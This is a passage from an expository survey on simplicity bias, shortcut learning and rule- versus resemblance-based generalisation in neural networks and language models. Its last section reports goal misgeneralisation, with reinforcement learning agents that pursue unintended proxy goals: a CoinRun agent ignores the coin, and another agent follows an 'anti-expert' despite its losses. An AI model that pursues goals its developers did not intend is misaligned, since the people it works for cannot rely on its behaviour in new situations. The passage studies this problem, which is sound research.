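Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn reply to such explanations in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. These explanations take a property of a single function, such as small weights or a short program, and call it simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this label makes a substantive assumption look like an application of Occam's razor, although the theorems they know of concern only whole classes of functions.

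Herrmann's criticism of the older theorem about short hypotheses also applies to Wilson's bound, even though the bound is about a single function and contains the length of that function's description, K(h). K(h) appears only because Wilson chose a prior that favours short programs. As he points out, the bound holds for any prior chosen before seeing the data. It is small only if some function that fits the data has a high prior probability, and nothing in the mathematics ensures that one does.

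Each side seems partly right. If a network fits 50,000 images and compresses to a small file, in a format we chose in advance, the bound gives good reason to expect it to succeed on new images from the same source. This doesn't require the world to be simple in general. But it does require that a small file can fit the labels, and for most possible labellings none can. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a soft preference over a universal class allows every function, but protects against overfitting only if the preference suits the problem.

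### Why the data might suit the networks

So we still need to know why the functions that networks favour also fit real data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* considers three kinds of answer.

One answer is that the world is simple. This could be a basic principle of reasoning, like Chen's principle about laws of nature, or a claim about what the world contains. Mingard and colleagues lean towards the second when they suggest that the success of neural networks in science reveals something deep about the structure of nature. That may be true, but the networks' success is what needed explaining, so this answer needs independent evidence that the world is simple.

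Another answer is that people make the data simple. People chose CIFAR-10's ten classes, its photographs and their labels. Choosing clear categories and collecting examples in a standard way may be enough to create simple patterns for a network to find, even if nobody intends to. This explanation is plausible for curated collections of images, but weaker for language models, which learn from huge amounts of text that people wrote for other purposes.

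The remaining answer replaces a general principle with assumptions that hold in one domain. In 2025, the philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward argued for an answer of this kind for images. They say that photographs of the real world have special statistical properties, including correlations among many pixels at once and regular relationships between patterns at different scales, and that deep networks are well suited to finding such structure.

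The experiments fit this local answer best. Teney and colleagues found that the bias of ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but too strong for some other tasks, which would be surprising if simplicity were a good guide everywhere. The local answer also explains less than Occam's razor seemed to explain, because researchers have to find out which bias suits each kind of data. Batterman and Woodward might not even call the structure they found in photographs simple.

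## When the simplest pattern fails on new kinds of data

Most of the evidence that simplicity helps neural networks comes from tests on new data from the same source as the training data. These tests may not reveal that a network relies on a spurious feature, which is a property that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A simplicity bias can lead a network to rely on a spurious feature when it is simpler than the reliable one.

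### Waterbirds on land

To study this problem, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds image dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and the background is the spurious feature. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, appear on water, and 95% of the landbirds appear in forests.

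A rule that uses only the background correctly labels 95% of the training images and 95% of new images made in the same proportions, but none of the waterbirds on land. If Sagawa and colleagues had left out the mismatched images, either the bird or the background would have been enough to predict every label, and no test on similar images could have shown which one a network used.

The network's 4,795 training images included some mismatched ones, among them 56 waterbirds on land. It labelled every training image correctly. On new images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds, it got 97.3% right on average, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It seems to have memorised many of the mismatched training images without learning from them to recognise birds. The average is still high because only 5% of the images are mismatched.

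A heavy penalty on large weights made the problem worse. Average accuracy stayed high, at 95.7%, but accuracy on the worst combination fell to 21.3%. The penalty kept the network from memorising the exceptions, so it got most examples of that combination wrong even in training.

Text has spurious features too. In one common task, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on the second sentence alone scored 61.6%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. One reason may be that the people who write these examples often use words like "never" in contradictions.

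### Shortcuts and the simplest feature

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such failures under one name and defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. For example, networks that recognised cows on grass failed to recognise them on beaches. Another network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did poorly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

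Animals take shortcuts as well. Rats once found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. They had appeared to be using subtle differences in colour, which surprised researchers because rats see colour poorly.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The training images always had stars in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network could therefore classify them by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. It learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed position. Larger collections of images don't necessarily prevent this kind of failure. Most cows stand on grass, for example, so a network could still learn to identify them by the grass.

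Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) suggested in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that networks take shortcuts because of their simplicity bias. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the two classes. Their simplest feature needed one piece. In more complex features, the two classes alternated in five or seven stripes, which need four or six pieces to separate.

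In one experiment, networks were trained on data that contained one simple feature and many striped ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the simple feature's values among the test examples, so that they no longer matched the labels, reduced accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the striped features at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the striped features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple feature was absent.

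The same thing happened with images in which a handwritten 0 appeared above a photograph of a car, or a 1 above a truck. All four types of network relied on the digit alone, although one of them scored 95.4% when given only the photographs.

Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature less reliable, so that it could predict only 95% of the labels, while each seven-stripe feature still predicted all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data, so the simplicity bias reduced accuracy even without a distribution shift.

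These experiments used partly synthetic data because researchers had no general definition of a feature, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. Networks trained on more natural images rely less exclusively on the simplest pattern. The Waterbirds network, for example, scored 60% or more on the mismatched combinations, whereas it would have scored 0% if it had used only the background.

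### How much data it takes to change the rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict how the feature a network uses will change as its training set grows. They start from the two-part code of the minimum description length principle. For a model p and N training examples, the expected total number of bits is

L(p) + N × (average of −log₂ p(y|x)),

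where L(p) is the number of bits that describe the model and p(y|x) is the probability it gives to the correct label y for input x. The average has two parts. One is the number of bits that even the best possible predictor would need, because labels can be partly random. The other is the excess from using p instead of that predictor. The first part is the same for every model, so the learner should choose the model that minimises

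L(p) + N × D(p),

where D(p) is the excess number of bits per example. The cost of describing the model is fixed, while the cost of its errors grows with N. Small training sets therefore favour models that are cheap to describe, and large ones favour models that predict well.

Suppose a spurious rule costs 200 bits to describe and 0.30 excess bits per example. The intended rule costs 2,000 bits and 0.10 per example. A third rule costs 12,000 bits and has no excess, because it memorises details of the particular environments in which people collected the data. It predicts those environments perfectly but fails in new ones. The totals are:

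| Training examples | Spurious rule | Intended rule | Environment-specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 2,100 | 12,000 |
| 50,000 | 15,200 | 7,000 | 12,000 |
| 200,000 | 60,200 | 22,000 | 12,000 |

The intended rule takes 1,800 more bits to describe than the spurious one but saves 0.20 bits per example, so it gives a shorter total description after 9,000 examples. The environment-specific rule takes another 10,000 bits and saves a further 0.10 bits per example, so it gives the shortest total description after 100,000. The preference for simplicity therefore causes the failure below 9,000 examples, but between 9,000 and 100,000 it prevents one by keeping the learner from adopting the complex rule that fits the training environments best.

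Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of training data can make a network more robust. This applies only when a rule that uses details of the environment predicts better than the intended rule. If the intended rule already predicts perfectly, more data never makes the learner abandon it. There may also be no amount of data at which the learner chooses the intended rule. If the environment-specific rule took only 2,500 bits to describe, the learner would switch to it directly from the spurious rule after about 7,700 examples, because the intended rule would never give the shortest total description.

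They tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit is at least 5. The intended feature is the digit's shape. The images come from two environments. In one, digits below 5 are green and the rest are red, and in the other the colours are reversed, so colour alone helps only if one environment is more common. Some images have a watermark in the last column of pixels, drawn from a set of random patterns that differs between the environments. A network that memorises these patterns can use them to identify the environment and then predict the label from the colour.

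In the first experiment, three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour alone was right 75% of the time, while shape was always right. Networks trained on few examples relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape. In the second experiment, the environments were equally common and 15% of the labels were flipped, so colour alone was useless and shape was right 85% of the time. Each environment also had 50 watermarks. Networks trained on a moderate number of examples relied on shape, but as the training set grew, they relied on the watermarks instead.

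To make predictions, Marty and colleagues needed a value of L(p) for each feature, which they estimated by prequential coding. They made versions of the data in which only one feature predicted the label, and trained networks on larger and larger samples. At each stage they measured how many more bits the network needed to encode the next labels than the final network would. The sum of these differences is the estimate of L(p). For instance, if the difference falls steadily from 1 bit per label to 0 over the first 2,000 examples, the estimate is about 1,000 bits, and if the fall takes 20,000 examples, it is about 10,000.

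They then varied the reliability of colour and shape and the number of watermarks. For each version, they compared the training set size at which they predicted the switch with the size at which shuffling one feature began to hurt a trained network's performance more than shuffling the other. The predicted and observed sizes were close, with a correlation of 0.976. Networks stopped relying on colour with less training data when colour was less reliable. This makes sense because a colour that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits per label to encode, and one that is right 75% of the time leaves 0.81. Adding more watermarks delayed the switch away from shape.

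This is strong evidence for the theory in a narrow setting. The networks were small, with two hidden layers, and the three features were easy to separate. They also moved gradually from one feature to another, while the theory predicts a sudden switch. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real features often overlap and are each partly predictive, so a network may blend several of them. Outside a designed benchmark, it would also be hard to tell where the window begins and ends, because that requires a separate cost for each feature, and nobody may have identified the features.

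### Short, easily learned or predictive?

Marty and colleagues measured how many examples a network needs to learn a feature, whereas L(p) is supposed to be the length of a description. In their experiments, a "simple" feature is therefore one that kind of network learns from few examples. Their prediction isn't circular, because they measured each feature separately and then predicted what would happen when the features competed.

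In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. In one experiment, the intended feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut only 85%, but the shortcut's values were multiplied by a factor 64 times as large as the intended feature's. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would. In another experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and both colours helped predict the label. When the circle was larger, a standard image network relied too much on the circle's colour, even if the square's colour was the better guide.

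Making a circle larger doesn't shorten the rule "answer by the colour of the circle", so description length in any ordinary language can't explain these results. A preference for small weights explains them a little better, since a feature with larger values needs a smaller weight to have the same effect. But Hermann and colleagues found little of this bias in linear models. It appeared when they added a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function, and it increased with depth.

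Availability can also depend on how common a feature is. Lim, Kim and Moon (*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, 2026) studied simplified networks in which the remaining error on a feature shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where t is training time and η is the learning rate. The number λ tends to be larger for features shared by large groups of examples. If one feature has ten times the λ of another, the network learns it ten times as fast. Shortcuts also kept more influence after training. On real image collections, including Waterbirds, Lim and colleagues found that shortcut features were less predictive than the intended ones but more available.

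A small example shows how strength and reliability combine. Suppose the intended feature has the value β_c for one class and −β_c for the other. The spurious feature has the values β_s and −β_s, and its sign matches the class with probability α. If a linear model starts with zero weights, the first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average of the feature times the label. This average is β_c for the intended feature and β_s(2α − 1) for the spurious one, so the spurious feature gets the larger weight when

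β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

If the spurious feature is right 95% of the time, it needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the intended one, compared with 2.5 times if it is right 70% of the time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses this condition and reports that a linear model's learned behaviour changes as predicted when the spurious feature's relative strength crosses the threshold.

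In this research, "simple" usually means easily learned. It can't just mean predictive, because networks often favour the less predictive feature. How easily a feature is learned depends on the network and the training method as well as on the feature. For example, Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, could not have learned the location of the stars and moons. Calling a feature easy to learn only because a network had learned it would explain nothing. Marty and colleagues avoid that problem by measuring ease of learning beforehand, and Hermann and colleagues by varying it deliberately. Shortcut learning is therefore weak evidence against preferring hypotheses with short descriptions, which is different from preferring easily learned features.

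### Can training prevent shortcuts?

One possible remedy is to weaken the simplicity bias. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a faster training method used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4. In simplified networks, gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same rate. The researchers also trained networks on images of handwritten digits, to which they added a single pixel whose position indicated the correct answer. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent relied on the digit for longer and scored better on images without the pixel, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

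They also found a case in which the simplicity bias clearly helped. A network had seven sources of input and seven outputs connected through a shared layer, and the task was the same for every pairing of source and output. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. The network trained with gradient descent learned the shared rule and succeeded on the other 35, while the one trained with simplified Muon fitted the training pairings perfectly but failed on the rest. Chang and colleagues also found that image networks with a stronger simplicity bias did better on unfamiliar sources. Weakening the bias therefore does not always help with new kinds of data.

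Sagawa and colleagues instead trained networks to minimise the error on whichever combination of bird and background had the highest error. Together with a heavy penalty on large weights, this raised accuracy on the worst combination to 84.6% and kept the average at 96.6%. However, someone had to know the background was spurious and label the background in every training image. Methods that target rare groups can also lose accuracy when the data within those groups changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that one method's accuracy on the worst combination fell by about 35% when the mix of species within the rare group changed.

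Another remedy is to collect more varied data. It is the best supported of the remedies because it supplies the evidence that was missing. In the invented example, suppose greater variety raises the spurious rule's excess from 0.30 to 1.00 bits per example. The intended rule then needs fewer total bits after 2,000 examples instead of 9,000. But the spurious feature's behaviour has to vary too. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that if that feature behaves the same way in every environment, even unlimited data may not reveal which feature is spurious. In one setting where the environments do differ, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how much they differ. Doubling γ therefore cuts the number of examples to a quarter, and a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

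If we can't get such data, we can train several networks that use different features. Training them independently isn't enough. When Shah and colleagues combined the predictions of independently trained networks, all of the networks still relied on the simplest feature. The training method has to make the networks use different features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) does this by training a network, finding the directions in which its weights are strongest, and training again without using those directions. Repeating this uncovered complex features in a case of extreme simplicity bias. According to the paper, it is still unclear whether the method works for larger networks, and no generic solution to simplicity bias is known.

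*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea after training. Some methods adapt a network to new, unlabelled images by adjusting it until its answers are more confident. When Shamsi and colleagues ran one such method five times with different random seeds, the resulting networks were almost equally confident, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Keeping several versions, making them differ more from each other and combining their answers improved on existing methods by 1 to 4 percentage points.

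The gains were also modest in a medical test by Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*. They trained networks to detect prostate tumours in infrared images and in ordinary images of the same tissue after staining. Networks scored 76.4% on the infrared images and 83.9% on the stained ones, even though the infrared images contain enough information to reconstruct the stained ones. The infrared networks had learned little beyond the overall colour. Retraining them on images with all spatial detail removed changed their accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

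Oh and colleagues tried 19 general remedies, which raised accuracy by 0.1 to 4.0 points. Altering the colours of training images added 3.3 points, and training five differing classifiers within one network added 3.2. The margins of error on these averages were 5 points or more, so the gains are uncertain. Oh and colleagues suggest the remedies fell short partly because infrared colour is a real sign of cancer as well as a source of shortcuts, so suppressing it also removes useful information. Converting the infrared images into stained ones, and giving the network both, raised accuracy to 84.7%, but this method requires paired images from which to learn the conversion.

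If we train a set of differing networks, we also have to choose between them. If one network uses the bird and another uses the background, and they agree on every training image, we can't use the training data to choose, and averaging their answers lets the wrong one affect the result. We need either someone who already knows which feature matters or labels for some images on which the networks disagree, such as a waterbird on land. We can use the networks' disagreements to find images worth labelling.

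## When networks generalise by resemblance

A network might compare a new case with its training cases on many features at once, instead of relying on the single feature that researchers usually look for when they study shortcuts. Psychologists call this exemplar-based generalisation, where an exemplar is a stored example. They contrast it with rule-based generalisation, which uses only as many features as it needs to separate the groups. Exemplar-based generalisation is a form of resemblance bias, and rule-based generalisation is a form of simplicity bias in which using fewer features counts as simpler.

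### Telling a rule from a resemblance

For most new cases, a rule and overall similarity give the same answer. To find out which one a learner uses, we need a case on which they differ, like the berry that was red but otherwise looked more like the poisonous ones. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, built such a test from coloured shapes with made-up names. A green shape is a "dax" and a purple shape is a "fep", whatever its outline. The learner sees one of three sets of examples and then has to name a green circle:

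| Condition | Examples | Answer by rule | Answer by resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | Either | Either |
| Zero shot | Green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep), purple diamond (fep) | Dax | Either |

In partial exposure, the purple diamond shows that a diamond can have either name, so colour is the only single feature that separates the groups. But the purple diamond has nothing in common with a green circle, so it makes no difference to a learner that compares the circle with each example. That learner still finds one dax with the circle's colour and one fep with its shape.

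Dasgupta and colleagues measure the bias towards exemplars as accuracy in the zero-shot condition minus accuracy after partial exposure. This difference is zero for a learner that follows the rule. The cue-conflict condition separately shows which feature the learner uses more readily.

They applied the test to a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. When no training review contained the word, the network correctly classified 84% of test reviews that contained it. In the partial-exposure condition, "film" appeared in half the training reviews of one sentiment and in none of the other. Accuracy fell to 30.1% on test reviews of the other sentiment that contained "film", so the bias towards exemplars was 54 points.

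The network scored only 19.7% in the cue-conflict condition. Resemblance alone doesn't explain such a low score, because a learner choosing between two equally similar examples should get about half right. The network also learned "film" more easily than sentiment. On photographs of faces, however, Dasgupta and colleagues found some bias towards exemplars even after allowing for how easily networks learned each feature. A small network trained to recognise blond hair correctly classified 68% of blond men when its training data contained no men, but only 50% when the data also included men with other hair colours. The extra photographs would not have reduced the accuracy of a learner that used only hair colour.

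### Learning from the prompt and from the weights

Language models are transformers, a type of network that can learn both from training, which changes its weights, and from examples in the prompt, which leave the weights unchanged. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, ran the partial-exposure test both ways on small transformers trained on artificial data. The transformers followed the rule when they had learned the examples in training, but when the examples appeared only in the prompt, they chose the two labels equally often, as a learner that judges by resemblance would.

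Dasgupta and colleagues had found a bias towards exemplars in networks that learned through their weights, so trained networks do not always follow the rule. The artificial data may have made the rule easier to follow, because each input had its two features in separate halves.

A language model with 70 billion parameters also differed from the small transformers. When its prompt paired the names of coloured shapes with nonsense labels, it partly followed the rule, while a model with one billion parameters judged almost purely by resemblance. Chan and colleagues got a small transformer to follow rules from the prompt by training it on sequences that required them. They suggest that rules using few features help in predicting ordinary text, and that only larger models learn this.

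Later work complicates the idea that weights hold rules and prompts hold examples. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and found that the models usually generalised more flexibly from the prompt. Reversals are a known weakness of fine-tuning. A model trained on "Ada's teacher is Ben" may be unable to say whose teacher Ben is, though a model that had learned the general rule relating teachers and pupils could answer in both directions. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning fails on a standard set of reversals even with 16 attempts at each. Lampinen and Chaudhry found, however, that fine-tuned models could manage reversals when the facts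 belonged to a larger structure of knowledge.

A model's weights also affect which things in its prompt it treats as alike. In *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), models that had learned categories in training were given a new property of one member only in the prompt, and they extended it to other members of the same category. The paper then tested two models with a billion parameters that had been trained to group one thing with a second, using prompts that grouped it with a third. As the prompt included more examples, the models switched to its grouping.

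### Invented adjectives and the number game

English can turn an adjective into a noun by adding "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives ending in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" and those ending in "-ish" take "-ness", so a rule and a comparison with known words predict the same noun. Adjectives ending in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-J, an older language model with public training data, on 50 invented adjectives for each of the four endings. They also fitted a rule-based model and an exemplar-based model to the same training data.

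The rule and exemplar models matched GPT-J equally well on the regular adjectives. On adjectives ending in "-ive" and "-ous", the exemplar model matched GPT-J 69% and 70% of the time, and the best rule model 66% for both. For the invented word "pepulative", the rule model gave "-ity", but GPT-J and the exemplar model gave "-ness", probably because "manipulativeness" is far more common in the training data than "manipulativity".

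This advantage is small and depends on counting every occurrence of a word. When the exemplar model counted each word only once, it did worse than the best rule model. Hofmann and colleagues also found that GPT-J was more confident about common nouns than rare ones, even in the regular classes. If a rule produced all the nouns in "-ishness", their individual frequencies should not matter. This frequency effect is good evidence that GPT-J stores individual words, but weaker evidence that it uses them to form new ones.

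Newer models seem to lean towards rules in the number game, Tenenbaum's task of guessing which numbers belong to a category. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) compared people with OpenAI's o1-mini on 255 sets of examples. They fitted a Bayesian model to each, with a prior that splits its probability between rules, such as "multiples of 5", and ranges, such as "20 to 30". The share given to rules was 0.9 for people and 1.0 for o1-mini, which is not a large difference.

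People and o1-mini differed more in how they used the hypotheses. People's answers fitted a model that averages over many hypotheses, while o1-mini's fitted one that picks the hypothesis under which the examples are most probable. If the only example is 10, that hypothesis is "just the number 10". Given a single example, o1-mini rarely accepted any other number, while people also accepted nearby numbers and numbers that fit the same rule.

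Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, describe a case with three examples, 15, 39 and 35. Only two of 11 people thought 41 was likely to belong with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 accepted it in all ten runs, because all the numbers are odd. But if the examples are random draws from a category of numbers up to 100, their probability is 1/50³ under "odd numbers" and 1/25³ under "15 to 39". They are therefore 8 times as likely under the range, so "odd numbers" is the more probable category only if its prior is more than 8 times as high. Wu and colleagues chose this case because the disagreement was so large, so we can't infer from it how often models settle on a short rule too soon.

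### What image networks find alike

A learner that judges by resemblance still needs some respects in which to compare things. For image networks, researchers have mostly studied shape and texture. In an influential experiment published in 2019, Robert Geirhos and other researchers made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. The usual score, as *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gives it, is

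shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape and N_texture count the pictures that the network classifies by shape and by texture. People mostly went by shape. Standard networks such as ResNet-50 choose the texture in 70–80% of cases, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

These pictures may exaggerate the difference. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the texture covered the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons. *Visual Anagrams* reports that blanking out the background texture raises a network's shape score, although the object's shape stays the same. People also found many of the textures hard to identify. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), their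 agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. They smoothed away texture, removed colour, or cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up an object's overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the shapes of its parts. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept:

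| | Texture smoothed | Colour removed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 100% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 92% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 95% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP | 95% | 98% | 96% | 76% |

The basic network depended most on the shapes of small parts. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, so these results may understate how much the network uses texture. They don't contradict the earlier experiment, since a network can rely on texture when it conflicts with shape and still do fairly well without it.

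The two ResNet-50 networks have the same design, so their training must explain the difference. Researchers have also increased shape bias by changing the training images. *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025) did so by training networks on line drawings before colour photographs. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), a method that emphasises edges brought a network's choices close to people's. Shuffling the pieces of a picture then reduced that network's accuracy more than it reduced an ordinary network's.

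The features a network relies on also depend on the subject of its training images. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on different collections, the networks trained on everyday photographs relied most on shape. Those trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on satellite images relied more on texture. Texture makes sense for satellite images, because fields and residential areas differ more in their surface patterns than in their outlines. Networks therefore seem to learn from their data which features matter for similarity, so no single similarity measure describes them all.

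### Analogies between strings of letters

Two things can also be alike in how their parts are related, even if the parts look different. Psychologists often test this with strings of letters. Suppose an invented alphabet runs m, q, a, t, z, "qat" changes to "qaz", and the task is to change "mqa" in the same way. The relation is "replace the last letter with the next one in the invented alphabet", which gives "mqt". Someone who copies the final z from the example writes "mqz", and someone who uses the ordinary alphabet writes "mqb".

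Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings in the ordinary alphabet. It matched or beat people in most settings. But the model had seen the ordinary alphabet many times, so it might have relied on similar problems in its training data. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People still did well, but GPT models did much worse. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy and Metaphors* (2026), one type of error was to replace the last letter with a fixed character, as in the answer "mqz". That rule fits the example but isn't the one the researchers intended. On analogies between stories,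 the order of the possible answers affected the models but not people.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that language models could solve the altered problems too. The models did better when they could run code to help with steps such as counting. This suggests that some errors came from trouble keeping track of positions in an unfamiliar alphabet rather than from failing to see the relation.

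Some newer models can solve letter-sequence analogies without much help. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 1,200 problems each in a scrambled alphabet. GPT-5.4 scored 99.2% when the relevant letters were one step apart and 97.3% when they were two steps apart. Kimi-K3 scored 90.5% and 85.3%. GLM-5.3 fell from 58.7% to 29.5%, below the 51.5% that people had scored on two-step problems in an earlier study. Qwen3.8-27B scored 62.7% overall on the two-step problems but only 3% on those that required repairing a faulty sequence.

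A model cannot score like GPT-5.4 by copying surface features or relying on the ordinary alphabet, so the early failures did not reveal a fixed limit of language models. But Long and colleagues used only one scrambled alphabet and six kinds of change, and letter strings are a narrow test of analogy. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) offers related evidence from invented languages whose rules appear in the prompt. Searches of eight collections of training text found only small matches to the prompts and answers, so the models probably did not succeed by recalling memorised text. However, applying a stated rule is easier to distinguish from relying on resemblance than working out a rule from examples is.

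### When the two explanations compete

Simplicity and resemblance are rival explanations only when they predict different answers. With kernels they can be the same bias, and with regular adjectives they predict the same nouns. In other cases, such as the berries, the answer that resemblance predicts depends on how much weight the learner gives each feature. A learner that gives colour more weight than shape will also call the green circle a dax, so the partial-exposure test needs the cue-conflict condition as well.

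The test also can't distinguish resemblance from a longer rule. "Dax if green and a diamond, otherwise fep" fits all three examples in partial exposure, and it makes the green circle a fep. Similarly, the network that judged film reviews may have learned to go by sentiment unless the word "film" appeared.

A better way to separate these explanations is to make test cases less and less like the stored examples without changing any feature the rule uses. A learner that follows the rule should do equally well on all of them, while one that judges by resemblance should do worse as the resemblance weakens. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) did something close to this by testing models on problems in a different form from those in training, such as graphs instead of ordinary language. Success depended more on how similar the closest training problem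 was than on how many similar problems there were. This fits a learner that judges by resemblance, although problems unlike any in training may also be harder in other ways.

The order in which a network learns things is less informative. Jian and Manning (2026) reported that GPT-2 began to distinguish classes of verbs, such as verbs of giving and verbs of motion, about 50 training steps before it distinguished verbs within a class, and concluded that it learned abstractions first. *Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) applied the same measurements to simulated learners that only memorise and treat every verb separately. One of these also appeared to learn the classes first in 85% of runs. The measurements produced this result because a difference between classes counted as soon as it was consistent, however small, while differences within a class had to reach a fixed size.

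Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that a network's knowledge of single words can be separated from its knowledge of classes, because the same weights hold both. If they are right, we can still measure how much a network's answers change when we change its examples, but we may not find a rule stored separately from those examples.

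## Why trained agents pursue unintended goals

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can fail in a way that resembles shortcut learning. An agent, such as a program that plays a video game, takes actions and receives rewards. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, to earn more reward. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, the rewards can't show which one the policy will follow elsewhere.

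Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained agent competently pursues, in new situations, an unintended goal that earned reward in training. A proxy goal is an unintended goal that leads to the same behaviour in training as the intended goal.

### The coin and the anti-expert

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem. One used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles but usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

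An agent that ignores the coin still picks it up fairly often, because the coin may be in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding lava and monsters. We therefore can't infer anything about an agent's goal from its success rate without comparing it with such a baseline.

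Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that higher percentages reduced it further.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an unintended failure in an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time. The agent gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed it past the obstacles, even though it could observe its own losses and so had the information it needed to stop. It did far worse than an agent moving at random.

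### Wrong goals, incompetence and wrong rewards

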